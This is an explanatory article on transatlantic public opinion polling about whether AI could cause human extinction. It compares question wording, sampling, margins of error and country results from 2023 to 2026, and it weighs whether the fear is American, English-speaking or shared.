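# European and American public opinion on whether AI could cause human extinction

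## The dispute, and how question wording changes the answer

Since 2023, pollsters in the United States, Britain and the European Union have asked the public whether artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity. A few philosophers and computer scientists had discussed the possibility for decades before it became front-page news that spring. In March, more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on developing the largest AI systems. In May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that placed "the risk of extinction from AI" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction risk here means the chance that AI causes the death of all humans, though many pollsters use looser phrases such as "destroy humanity" or "end the human race".

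### Three versions of the claim

Calling this fear an American phenomenon can mean that more Americans than Europeans have it, or that it began in America and spread. It can also mean that the fear is characteristic of English-speaking countries generally, in which case Britain is grouped with America.

European critics have mostly focused on how the fear of extinction spread. In January 2024, *The longtermist fear of a future malevolent superintelligence is hindering our progress*, a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, blamed the fear on longtermism, the view that shaping the far future should be today's first priority. It called it regrettable that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, had alluded to extinction risk in her 2023 State of the Union address. The Friedrich Naumann Foundation, a German liberal foundation, holds that the debate "did not arise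 organically" and attributes it to a network of donors close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity by calculation. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin-based advocacy group, argue that such ideas attract outsized resources because they suit Silicon Valley's ambitions. AlgorithmWatch's newsletter article *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* likens the industry's use of the theme to the tactics of tobacco companies.

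"American" is a loose label for what these critics describe. Jaan Tallinn, a donor on the Naumann Foundation's list, is Estonian, and philosophers at Oxford did much to develop longtermism. The critics are also writing about funders, companies and politicians, so their claims don't show what the public in any country believes.

The version about English-speaking countries has a narrower source, Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*, which cites a nine-country survey as evidence that left-wing hostility to AI is "distinctly Anglo-American". The survey measured whether people think AI harms society, not whether they think it will kill everyone.

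Polls can test two of these versions directly. Asking Americans, Britons and, say, Germans the same question shows who is more afraid and whether British opinion is closer to American or continental opinion. Polls are much weaker evidence on whether the fear spread from America to Europe, because respondents don't report where their fears came from. At most, polls can show when worry rose. Monmouth University (2023) found that 55% of Americans in January 2023 were at least somewhat worried that intelligent machines could threaten the human race's existence, up from 44% in 2015, so a good deal of American worry came before the open letters. Showing that this worry then spread to Europe would require repeated European polls from the same years. Even if European worry rose after American worry, the rise might have come from Europeans watching the same films and trying the same chatbots.

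### What pollsters ask, and whom

Pollsters use four kinds of question about extinction. Concern questions measure how worried respondents are about an outcome, and likelihood questions measure how likely they think it is. In list questions, respondents choose from a fixed list the cause of extinction they think is most likely. In unprompted questions, they answer in their own words without seeing any options.

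Most of the respondents come from opt-in panels, pools of people who signed up to take surveys and whose answers the pollster weights to match the population. YouGov, the polling firm behind many of the figures below, draws a random sample of people from a US census survey, finds panel members who resemble them, and then weights by age, race, education, past vote and similar traits. These steps correct for a panel with too many graduates, but not for one with too many people who are at ease with technology. That could matter here, because in an April 2023 YouGov poll, 63% of Americans who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, against 37% of those who never used them. Some surveys, such as the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), recruit respondents at random instead of relying on volunteers.

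Every sample also has a margin of error, the range within which chance alone would move a result 95 times in 100. For a share *p* among *n* randomly chosen people, it is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or 3.1 percentage points for an even split among 1,000 people. Weighting widens the margin, from 2.7 points to 3.5 in the Annenberg survey of 1,330 adults. The margin on a gap between two polls is larger still, about 1.4 times as large when the polls are the same size, so two polls of 1,000 people need to differ by more than four points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The margin of error doesn't account for a skewed panel or a loaded question.

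### How far wording moves the American figure

American polls from the first seven months of 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, show how much the wording of a question can change the answer. The table below compares results from Monmouth and YouGov with those of two other organisations. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group with ties to effective altruism, surveyed 2,444 adults in April. The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank that campaigns for regulation, commissioned YouGov to survey 1,001 voters in July and announced the results in *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*.

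| Pollster, 2023 | Type of question | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, July | Concern | At least somewhat concerned about a threat to the human race's existence | 76% |
| Monmouth University, January | Concern | At least somewhat worried about the same threat | 55% |
| YouGov, April | Concern | Very or somewhat concerned that AI will end the human race | 46% |
| YouGov, April | Likelihood | At least somewhat likely, with no time limit | 44% |
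| Rethink Priorities, April | Likelihood | At least moderately likely within 50 years | 22% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Likelihood | At least moderately likely within 10 years | 9% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | List | AI is the likeliest cause of extinction | 4% |

The 76% needs the most care because voters were rating their concern, although AIPI announced it as the share who "believe" AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence. AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list its editors kept updating, records the answers: 24% chose "extremely" concerned, 19% "very", 33% "somewhat" and 18% "not at all". Three of the four options therefore counted as concern. YouGov's April scale had two options on each side, so a mildly uneasy person could choose "not very concerned", as 23% did according to YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that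 AI* (2023). Adding them to the 46% gives 69%, which closes most of the gap with AIPI's figure. The rest may come from AIPI's softer wording (a "threat" to existence is less than the end of it), from polling voters instead of all adults, or from three more months of news.

YouGov had already tested whether its wording had skewed the answers. In its first poll, of 20,810 adults on 3 April, 19% said they were very concerned that AI could cause human extinction and 27% said they were somewhat concerned. But this was the last of three questions. The first two were about whether AI would overtake human intelligence and whether respondents favoured a pause, and the pause question quoted the open letter's phrase "profound risks to society and humanity". After criticism in the press and on social media, YouGov wrote a new questionnaire and put it to 1,000 adult citizens between 7 and 11 April.

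This time the pollsters left out the question on intelligence and moved the one about the pause to after the extinction questions. They first asked how likely humanity was to end from any cause, over periods from ten years to a million years. They then asked how likely AI was to cause this, with "impossible" as an option, and put the concern question only to people who had not chosen it. They also asked about eight other possible causes, including nuclear weapons, an asteroid and an alien invasion. The purpose was to avoid making respondents accept that AI could end humanity before they answered.

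The result barely changed, with 18% very concerned, 28% somewhat concerned and 10% saying it was impossible. This is good evidence that the lead-in questions had not produced the 46%, but it is not conclusive. YouGov made all the changes at once, and adding a list of catastrophes might have raised concern by as much as removing the pause question lowered it. AI ranked fifth of the nine causes listed, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%), and just ahead of an act of God (42%).

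Rethink Priorities thought the problem was the word "concerned", which a respondent might use to mean that extinction is probable, that it would be terrible, or that they often worry about it. Its researchers asked about these separately. When they asked about daily life, 72% of Americans said they worried only a little or not at all about any negative effects of AI. When they asked how likely extinction was by a given date, the share who took it seriously was well below YouGov's 44%. The 4% is lower still because respondents had to pick one cause. Someone who gives AI a one-in-ten chance of ending humanity and nuclear war a one-in-five chance will pick nuclear war, as 42% did, and won't be counted in the 4%.

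Answers also differ when surveys ask for a number. AI Impacts lists two American surveys from 2023 on the probability of human extinction from AI over roughly the next century. The polling firm Public First offered six options and got a median of 1%. Rethink Priorities got a median of 15% in a June survey.

### The British figures

British results shift in the same way. In the week of the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023, YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic* reported that 18% of Britons thought first of risks to humanity's survival when AI came up, while half thought first of everyday matters such as jobs. The figures had hardly changed since May, despite six months of news coverage. This question measures what AI brings to mind, so someone who thinks first of jobs may still fear extinction when asked about it.

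In the summer of 2024, Rethink Priorities asked 1,452 adults in Great Britain to write down the three things most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. An estimated 9% mentioned AI, compared with 58% for climate change and 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. When YouGov showed Britons a list in 2023, about 17% picked AI and 38% picked climate change. Respondents to the open question gave more answers on average, which should have raised the share naming each cause. The share naming climate change was higher than in YouGov's poll, but the share naming AI was lower. Rethink's researchers suggest that people may not think of AI until they see it listed, or may think of it but be embarrassed to write it down.

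### Whether the answers are opinions at all

A sceptic can take all this as a reason not to compare countries. Most people have never had cause to consider whether AI will drive humans extinct, so they form an answer when a pollster asks, and that answer depends heavily on the wording. Rethink's researchers themselves worried about collecting "pseudo-opinions". Around half of Britons told YouGov in 2023 that they had little or no understanding of AI.

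The answers are also hard to reconcile with one another. In YouGov's redesigned poll, fewer Americans were concerned about the human race ending (43%) than about AI ending it (46%), although AI is only one way the human race could end. A quarter were concerned about alien invasion. *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (AI Impacts, 2023) concludes that true attitudes to extinction risk, "insofar as they exist", must lie well below the 15% median, since the public ranks several other dangers higher. *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* (Android Central, 2025) covers an October 2025 survey in which 61% of Americans also thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. A person could hold both views, but the combination needs explaining.

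The fear also does not seem to guide what people do. The sceptic's best single piece of evidence is a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026, discussed by Jain (2026) in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. It found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6% of all voters placed AI among their two most important issues. 25% of voters expected extinction but did not rank AI as important, which leaves about 2% who did both. Voters who expect extinction are therefore hardly more likely than anyone else to treat AI as a political priority.

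It is weaker evidence that nobody means what they say. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), a paper on communicating AI risk, points to a well-documented tendency to avoid reminders of one's own death, and to the difficulty of engaging with a danger that has no personal reference point. Either could keep people from acting on a sincere belief. The answers are also steadier than the sceptic would predict. When YouGov repeated its concern question to Americans in November 2023, 43% were concerned. YouGov (2025) reports 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June. (In early 2026 the firm asked about "a technology" instead of AI, so the 41% in YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* does not strictly continue the series.) Random answers would also produce a steady average, but not the age gap in the redesigned 2023 poll, where 60% of adults under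 30 were concerned, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. The answers therefore reflect something about the respondents, even if it is closer to a mood than to a considered forecast.

Asking a question with the same wording in each country may be enough to compare them, even if the wording inflates concern. If it adds 15 points in both Britain and France, both figures will be too high, but the gap between them will be correct. However, the wording may not have the same effect in each country. "Concerned" may be stronger or weaker in translation, one public may be more willing to say "don't know", and one country's panel may lean further towards heavy users of AI. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of the polling literature, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warn that results depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing, but they still find stark differences between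 countries.

Polls that use the same wording in each country do find differences, but not always in the same direction. YouGov's *English-speaking western countries more negative about AI than western Europeans* reports a divide in general sentiment across nine countries. The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, asked Americans and Dutch people to name the most likely causes of human extinction in their own words. According to Rethink Priorities, about 7% of the Americans and about 11% of the Dutch mentioned AI. Those samples were much smaller than Rethink's British one, so the four-point gap is weak evidence that the Dutch are more afraid, but it does not support the idea that Americans are.

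## The case that fear of extinction is shared across the Atlantic

YouGov has asked Britons and Americans similar questions about the causes of human extinction, with nearly identical results. Respondents pick up to three likely causes from a list that includes "robots/artificial intelligence". YouGov (2023) found that 17% of Britons picked it, and YouGov (2025) found that 16% of Americans did. The leading causes were also in the same order in both countries.

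| Cause picked | Britain, 2023 | United States, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 55% |
| Climate change | 38% | 34% |
| A pandemic | 29% | 26% |
| Robots or artificial intelligence | 17% | 16% |

A one-point gap on AI could easily be due to chance. YouGov weighted its 1,128 American respondents so unevenly that one person could count as five people and another as a twentieth of a person, which makes the sample less precise than its size suggests. The effective sample size is approximately the number of respondents divided by 1 + *s*², where *s* is the standard deviation of the weights. YouGov gives *s* as 0.851, so the effective sample is 1,128/1.724, or about 654 people. The margin of error on the American figure of 16% is then 1.96 × √(0.16 × 0.84/654), or 2.8 points. If the British figure is about as precise, the margin of error on the gap is four points, so Britons could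 have been anywhere from three points less likely to five points more likely than Americans to pick AI.

A bigger problem is that YouGov published the British result soon after the Center for AI Safety's statement had put extinction in the headlines, but polled Americans two years later. The figures may match only because the British poll caught a peak in concern and the American poll did not.

### The same list in nine countries

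The American poll was part of a wider study, which removes most of this problem. In August 2025 YouGov surveyed people in Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States. Ecommerce Germany's *AI in Germany* lists samples ranging from 947 people in Denmark to 2,316 in Germany. YouGov reports the results as ranges across the countries, with 9–16% picking AI and 53–65% picking nuclear war. The American figure for AI was 16%, so no other public surveyed was more likely to pick it. Britain's figure fell within the same range, so it had not risen since 2023 and may have fallen considerably.

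This result gives mixed support to the idea of a shared fear. The United States ranked first, alone or jointly, and the lowest country was seven points behind. The margin of error for the gap between the American sample and a sample of about 1,000 people is three to four points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference, although the lowest of nine results tends to understate the true figure. The lowest country may not be European, since the range also covers Canada and Australia. Even in the United States, 84% of people left AI off their list when they could choose three items, so if the fear is an American phenomenon, most Americans don't have it in a form that this question detects.

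The result of a list question also depends on what else people fear. Among American Democrats, 56% picked climate change and 35% a pandemic, compared with 12% and 19% of Republicans. That left Democrats with fewer choices for AI, which 12% of them picked, compared with 18% of Republicans. The six-point gap on AI could be due to chance in groups of this size (406 Democrats and 286 Republicans), but the gap on climate change is too large for that. A European country where climate change dominates the list could rank low on AI for the same reason, even if its people are no less worried about AI.

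### Six countries in September 2026

Likelihood questions avoid this difficulty because respondents judge AI on its own. In September 2026, Politico published a poll by Public First that asked people in six Western countries about the risk that advanced AI destroys humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk. Loupia (2026), in *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l’humanité*, puts the French share at 62.3% and adds that only Germans and Spaniards were markedly less likely to agree.

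The French figure counts against the claim that the fear is American. It is four or five points below the American figure, which is about the largest gap that chance would usually produce between two samples of 1,000. Because France isn't an English-speaking country, its figure also counts against the version of the claim that groups Britain with America. But the German and Spanish results show that the fear isn't equally common across Europe. The clearest division in this poll was within continental Europe, with France on one side and Germany and Spain on the other. Spaniards were the most positive about AI in general in YouGov's nine-country study, so their lower figure may reflect a wider optimism about the technology.

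Someone who gives AI a 5% chance of destroying humanity could reasonably call that a moderate risk, or even a high one, so the two-thirds of Americans and 62% of the French who saw "at least a moderate risk" don't necessarily expect AI to kill everyone. In the poll that Jain discussed, from three months earlier, only 27% of American voters said that extinction from AI was likely. Some of the difference may come from events in between, or from polling voters instead of the general public, but most of it probably comes from "at least a moderate risk" being a lower threshold than "likely".

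Translation aside, a low threshold matters less when comparing countries, but it can still hide a difference in intensity. A French person who sees a moderate risk and an American who sees a very high one both count towards the majority, so the two publics could match on this measure even if one were much more frightened. The share choosing the highest level of risk in each country would better test whether Americans are unusually afraid. The poll does show that majorities in both France and the United States take the possibility seriously.

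### American concern since 2023

YouGov's concern series only partly supports the idea that the fear is firmly established in the United States, as it might be if it were especially American. The table shows the share of Americans who were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race.

| When YouGov asked | Concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| November–December 2024 | 36% |
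| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |
| March–April 2026 | 45% |

MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports the low point of 36%, from a survey of 1,110 adults, and YouGov (2026) reports the latest figure of 45%, from 1,099. Chance could account for a gap of about five points between polls of this size and weighting. The fall to the low point and the later recovery were both larger than that, but the difference between the first and latest figures was not. After three years of major improvements in AI, American concern was back where it had started, with 18% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, each within a point of the first figures from April 2023.

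The 2026 survey also shows that extinction is far from Americans' main worry about AI. While 18% were very concerned about the end of the human race, 63% were very concerned about deepfakes (realistic fake video and audio), 54% about the loss of privacy and 45% about AI replacing jobs. Britons had similar priorities in 2023, when YouGov asked a different question and found that far more of them thought first of AI's everyday effects than of its apocalyptic potential. In both countries, people who fear extinction are part of a much larger group who worry about ordinary harms.

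Other American polls can't extend the series. In October 2025, a YouGov survey for Yahoo, covered by Android Central, found that 53% of Americans thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity someday. Placed between YouGov's 44% of April 2023 and the 27% from the voters' poll of mid-2026, that figure would suggest a rise followed by a steep fall, at a time when the concern series was nearly flat. Differences in wording and sampling are a likelier explanation. The 73% in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the end of September, calls for the same caution. Quinnipiac asked about concern over a "potential threat" to human survival, and similarly soft wording had already produced AIPI's 76% in 2023.

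Americans' concern about AI ending humanity has split by ideology since 2023, when 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. A YouGov poll for *The Economist* later that month found a similar divide by party over AI risks in general. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats called these risks very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

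This makes "American fear" a less useful category than it was in 2023. American liberals and conservatives now differ by 17 points, while Americans and the French differ by four or five on Politico's question. The two gaps come from different questions, so their sizes aren't strictly comparable. Still, an explanation based on national character would have to account for why American conservatives are no more worried than they were three years ago.

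### Whether Europeans are only echoing American warnings

A critic can accept all these figures and still argue that Europeans imported the fear. On this view, prominent people in the AI industry issue warnings, newspapers everywhere repeat them, and Europeans then repeat them to pollsters. Britain's list results fit this account well. The share of Britons picking AI was 5% in 2016 and only 7% in February 2022, then rose to 17% in 2023. AI was the only cause on the list whose share rose in those last 15 months, and YouGov linked the rise to the year's headlines and the Center for AI Safety's statement.

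The rise also seems to have been shallow. Between 9% and 11% of Britons thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime, no more than the year before. If the warnings had convinced many people that they were in new danger, this figure should have risen. A simpler reading is that AI came to mind more readily when people were asked about extinction, while their view of humanity's prospects stayed much the same.

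Another question in the same survey fits less well with the idea that the warnings suddenly brought this fear to Britain, because it shows that British unease about AI was already growing before them. In 2023, 64% of Britons wanted the government to make realistic contingency plans for threats from robots and AI. YouGov reports that this was 20 points higher than in 2022 and 37 points higher than in 2016, which implies 44% in 2022 and 27% in 2016. Nearly half the increase had happened by February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out and more than a year before the open letters. Monmouth's American figures rose over a similar period. However, wanting a plan is a weaker attitude than fearing extinction, and the Covid-19 pandemic may have made Britons keener on contingency planning of every kind.

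Even the jump of 2023 could have been caused by either ChatGPT or the warnings, since both arrived between YouGov's two British polls, and polls can't separate the effect of using AI from the effect of reading about it. By August 2025, between 54% and 71% of people in each of the nine countries YouGov surveyed had used AI for personal purposes. Europeans who use chatbots can see that the technology is powerful without hearing it from an American executive. Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were also more worried than average in late 2024, at 49% against 36%, although they will have read more of the warnings too.

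The American polling also weakens the import argument. If fear that rises and falls with the news is borrowed, then much of the American fear is borrowed too, because it fell by ten points after the first wave of warnings and later recovered. Americans and Europeans would then both have learned to worry from a small number of researchers and executives. That is a reasonable criticism of how the debate began, and close to what the Brussels and Berlin critics argue, but it does not make the resulting public opinion more American than European.

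In September 2026 a new round of warnings from people in the industry reached several countries at once, which makes that month look like a good test of whether the fear is shared. YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026), a one-question British poll dated 10 September, asked whether AI ending all human life was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". This question is a poor match for the American series. A person can think extinction is realistic but too remote to be concerned about, and someone who thinks it unrealistic can hardly be placed on the American scale at all. Soon afterwards YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* tied its findings to "a series of warnings" that week. The rising worry in that headline is about AI's impact generally, so it is not by itself evidence that more Britons feared extinction.

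The timing of polls also creates a bias, because pollsters ask about extinction more often when it is in the news, as they did in the spring of 2023 and again that September. A series of such polls will tend to show the public at its most alarmed. This affects the Politico figures for every country, including the United States.

Earlier figures suggest that the September warnings do not fully explain American opinion. In March 2026, six months before the warnings, YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about the danger that "a technology" would end the human race. The parties had already begun to diverge on this closely related question. Coverage of the warnings may have widened the gap, but people responded to it in very different ways. In Europe, too, an explanation based on imported headlines would have to account for why they alarmed the French so much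 more than the Germans.

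## The case that English-speaking countries worry more than continental Europe

On another reading of the polls, people in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia are all more pessimistic about AI than continental Europeans. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* presents American pessimism as part of a pattern across the "Anglosphere" that "isn't uniquely American". If so, the critics in Brussels and Berlin have misplaced the divide, which separates the English-speaking countries from most of the EU.

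### Surveys that show a divide

YouGov's nine-country study of August 2025 also asked about AI more broadly, and English-speaking and continental European countries differed on most questions. Between 25% and 28% of people in each English-speaking country thought AI would bring more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 42% of Danes and 49% of Spaniards. Between 31% and 36% thought the drawbacks would be greater, compared with 14–27% in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. YouGov also asked about AI's effects so far in 17 areas of life, and people in English-speaking countries tended to be more negative across all of them. The countries differed most on job security, where the share who saw a positive effect minus the share who saw a negative one was −56 for Britain, +6 for Italy and +10 for Spain.

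The French polling company Ipsos (2025) found the same grouping in a survey of 23,216 people in 30 countries, nearly all of them online and under 75. In March and April 2025 it asked whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence make me nervous". Agreement was 67% in Australia, 64% in the United States, Canada and Ireland, and 61% in Britain. In continental Europe it ranged from 40% in Poland to 55% in Sweden and Hungary.

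Ipsos gives a margin of error of 3.5 points for samples of 1,000, such as the British one, and 5 points for samples of 500, such as the Swedish one. The margin on the gap between the two is √(3.5² + 5²), or 6.1 points, so the six-point gap between Britain and Sweden falls just within it and could be due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, because all five English-speaking countries ranked above all ten continental ones, which a random ordering would produce about once in 3,000 tries. The countries divide less clearly on excitement about AI products, which 38% of Americans and 37% of Britons reported, compared with 34% of Swedes and 32% of Belgians.

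The newest figures come from Mandate, a polling company that questioned nearly 14,000 people in the United States, Britain and seven continental countries. Tibor Dessewffy, a Hungarian sociologist, discussed them in Social Europe in September 2026. Half of Americans and 46% of Britons said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% across the continental countries.

As many as 57% of progressive voters in the United States and Britain see AI as harmful, whereas comparable voters in Hungary, Poland and Spain mostly give positive or neutral answers. Many continental Europeans have yet to make up their minds, so Dessewffy thinks the European left still has a choice. Dessewffy argues that it should embrace the technology, protect workers and write the rules, rather than import a culture war in which "the left owns the fear and the right owns the future". Voters who already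 find AI useful, on this view, would soon tire of a ban. Dessewffy adds that few voters rank AI highly but those who do feel strongly, so a party could easily lose a coalition over the issue even though it can't build one on it.

Other data support the idea that AI politics differ on the continent. English, Posthofen and colleagues analysed surveys of almost 25,000 people in 12 countries and found that supporters of the populist right in Spain (Vox), France (Marine Le Pen) and the Netherlands (Geert Wilders's party) were more likely than other voters never to use AI. But people can avoid chatbots without thinking them harmful, and the researchers warn that age differences may explain part of the pattern. Dessewffy's window could also close quickly, judging by the United States, where liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned about extinction as recently as 2023.

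### Explanations for the gap

Ipsos suggests that people are nervous about AI where they don't trust their government to regulate it. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to do so responsibly, the lowest share of the 30 countries surveyed. The share was 39% in Britain, 40% in Canada and 61% in Poland, the least nervous European country.

Across the ten continental countries, a straight-line fit shows nervousness rising by roughly four points for every ten-point fall in trust. Trust averaged 41% in the English-speaking countries and 49% on the continent, so the English-speaking countries should be about three points more nervous. The actual gap was nearly 15 points (64% against 49%). Ten countries are too few for a precise estimate, but trust probably explains only a small part of the gap. In both Ireland and Germany, for example, 49% of people trusted their government on AI, yet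 64% of the Irish were nervous, compared with 46% of Germans.

Dessewffy points instead to data centres, the buildings that house the computers running AI. In Mandate's survey, 63% of Americans said that one next door would be bad news, two to three times the share in European countries. But this can't explain why Britain resembles America, because British views on data centres are closer to those on the continent. In a 15-country poll by Public First, covered by TechInformed, 26% of Americans supported building more data centres, compared with roughly a third of people in Britain, Germany and France.

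The timing also counts against the idea that data centres are turning Americans against AI. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, American opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% over four months in 2026, while views of AI overall held steady. Public First's *The opposition to data centers* (2026), which calls the opposition "uniquely American", also reports that people who think AI is bad for society are considerably more opposed to data centres. Dislike of AI may well be causing the opposition to data centres.

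Dessewffy also argues that Europeans worry less because the wave of job losses blamed on AI has not yet reached Europe, but gives no employment figures. The polls offer mixed support. In YouGov's study, Britons and Australians were the most likely to think AI would destroy more jobs than it creates (66%), but this was the most common answer in all nine countries. When Ipsos asked about the next three to five years, 43% of Americans and 42% of Britons expected AI to make their country's job market worse, as did 43% of people in France, Sweden and Poland and 47% in Hungary. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) describes similar pessimism across 37 countries, so pessimism about jobs can hardly explain why the English-speaking countries differ.

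How much people use AI is an even less reliable guide. Mandate found that 37% of Britons and 47% of Americans used a chatbot weekly, against 65% of Spaniards, which might suggest that familiarity makes people comfortable. But Dessewffy takes the low British and American figures as a sign of scepticism, which would make them a result of the divide rather than its cause. English and colleagues found a different order, with 37% of Americans using AI at least weekly in their personal lives, compared with 35% of Italians, about a quarter of the French and 23% of Britons. Americans were nonetheless among the most negative.

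In September 2026 the polling company Gallup described a "Paradox of the Worried West", in which wealthy countries with many daily users of AI tended to be more fearful of it, as Gault (2026) reported in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*. Pew Research Center (2026), an American polling organisation, found that Americans' chatbot use had risen substantially since the summer of 2024, but that more US adults still expected AI to have a negative effect on society than a positive one.

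English and colleagues suggest that the divide may only be a delay. English-speaking countries have often gone through social and commercial changes a few years before the rest of Europe, so their pessimism could be an early warning for the EU. Ipsos's figures show little sign of this up to 2025. Over the previous two years, the share of people who said they were nervous stayed at 46% in Germany, fell from 52% to 50% in France and from 50% to 44% in Italy, and rose from 63% to 64% in the United States. Hungary is the main exception, with a rise of nine points.

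### What averaging "Europe" hides

The divide between English-speaking countries and continental Europe was much less clear in a survey that used a different question and method. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reported whether people in 25 countries were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Half of Italians and 47% of Greeks were more concerned than excited, similar to Americans (50%) and Australians (49%). Britons, at 39%, were level with Spaniards.

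The Economics Observatory reads these results as showing other English-speaking countries close behind the United States. That is fair for Australia and perhaps for Canada (45%), but Britain was 11 points behind the United States and only two points above the 37% average of the nine EU countries surveyed. Those nine countries ranged from 29% in Germany to 50% in Italy. This 21-point range is more than double the roughly nine-point gap between the EU average and the average of the four English-speaking countries.

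The table shows these results alongside the Ipsos figures and those of English and colleagues for late 2025. The last column gives the share who thought AI had a positive effect on society minus the share who thought the effect was negative.

| Country | Nervous about AI products | More concerned than excited | Net view of AI's effect on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64% | 50% | −23 |
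| Australia | 67% | 49% | −10 |
| Canada | 64% | 45% | −2 |
| Britain | 61% | 39% | −23 |
| Netherlands | 52% | 34% | +2 |
| Spain | 51% | 39% | +20 |
| France | 50% | 35% | −13 |
| Germany | 46% | 29% | −5 |
| Italy | 44% | 50% | +3 |
| Poland | 40% | 37% | +1 |

The English-speaking countries group together only in the first column. In the last column, the French are more negative than Australians and Canadians, and on AI's effect on the economy they were the most negative of all (−14, against −10 for Britons and −6 for Americans). Only the United States is at or near the pessimistic end of all three columns. These results therefore support the older claim that general pessimism is especially American about as well as the claim that it is typical of English-speaking countries. In a 2026 Public First poll, according to GZERO Media (2026), the United States and Canada had the highest net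 share of people expecting AI to make society worse.

Italy's position is the oddest, among the calmest countries in the first column but tied for most concerned in the second. This may be partly because the surveys reached different people. Poushter and colleagues' figures for Italy, Greece and the rest of the EU come from telephone interviews, whereas Ipsos surveyed Italians online and left out people over 74. In the telephone survey, 58% of Italians aged 50 and over were more concerned than excited, compared with 34% of those under 35. The gap was wider in Greece (59% against 18%), where people who were online almost constantly were also far less concerned than those who were not. An online sample that misses older and less connected people would make such countries look calmer than they are. The effect would be smaller in the United States, where the age gap was only seven points.

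Differences in survey method also complicate the comparison with America. Pew surveyed Americans through a randomly recruited panel, and most answered online. People often give more positive answers to an interviewer than to a screen, so Americans may look more worried than they would have by telephone. Even so, Italians and Greeks, who were interviewed by telephone, were as worried as Americans. Interviewers also telephoned people in Britain, Canada and the other continental countries surveyed, so comparisons among those countries avoid this problem. Poushter and colleagues found that Canadians were modestly more worried than people in most of the EU, and Britons barely more.

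Neutral answers also hide concern. In Mandate's survey, between 41% and 45% of people in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary were neutral about AI's merits or didn't know. Someone who expects both great benefits and serious harm could easily be in this group. On the Pew question, only 29% of Germans were more concerned than excited, 21 points below the American figure, but another 53% were equally concerned and excited. Counting both groups, 82% of Germans and 88% of Americans were at least as concerned as they were excited, a gap of six points.

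Nationality is a poor guide to any one person's view. *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence* (Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro, 2026) analysed attitudes to job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery in 29 countries. Differences between countries accounted for only 5–7% of the variation, and differences between people in the same country accounted for the rest. The divide could still be real, because even a large gap between countries accounts for little of the variation between individuals. If 50% of one group and 35% of an equally large group think AI harmful, as in Mandate's results for America and the continent, group membership explains 0.075²/(0.425 × 0.575), or about 2%, of the variation. Views also differed within Britain in the Pew survey, where 47% of British women were more concerned than excited, the same share as in Greece, compared with 32% of British men,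 a share closer to Sweden's.

### General unease and fear of extinction

None of these questions mentions extinction, and general unease about AI is probably a poor proxy for fear of extinction. In the Pew survey, 54% of Americans aged 50 and over were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 47% of those under 35. But YouGov's redesigned poll of April 2023 found fear of extinction far more common among the young. Similarly, people who were online almost constantly were more likely than others to be excited about AI, but in 2023 Americans who often used AI tools were much more likely than non-users to fear that it would end humanity.

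If groups within one country can dislike AI without worrying much about extinction, or the reverse, so can whole countries. A public with many older, less connected people might dislike AI intensely because of fraud, job losses or the loss of human contact, but rarely think about extinction. A younger public could be enthusiastic about AI and still consider it dangerous.

General worry about AI and fear of extinction overlap to some extent. GZERO Media reports that many respondents in Public First's global poll described AI "taking control" as a major source of anxiety, alongside job losses and misuse. But answers to a general question don't distinguish people with that fear from people who are tired of fake videos. When YouGov asked people in nine countries about extinction directly, the large differences in sentiment shrank. English and colleagues report that an average of 13% picked AI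 as a likely cause, one point below the share who picked the bees dying out and three points below the American figure.

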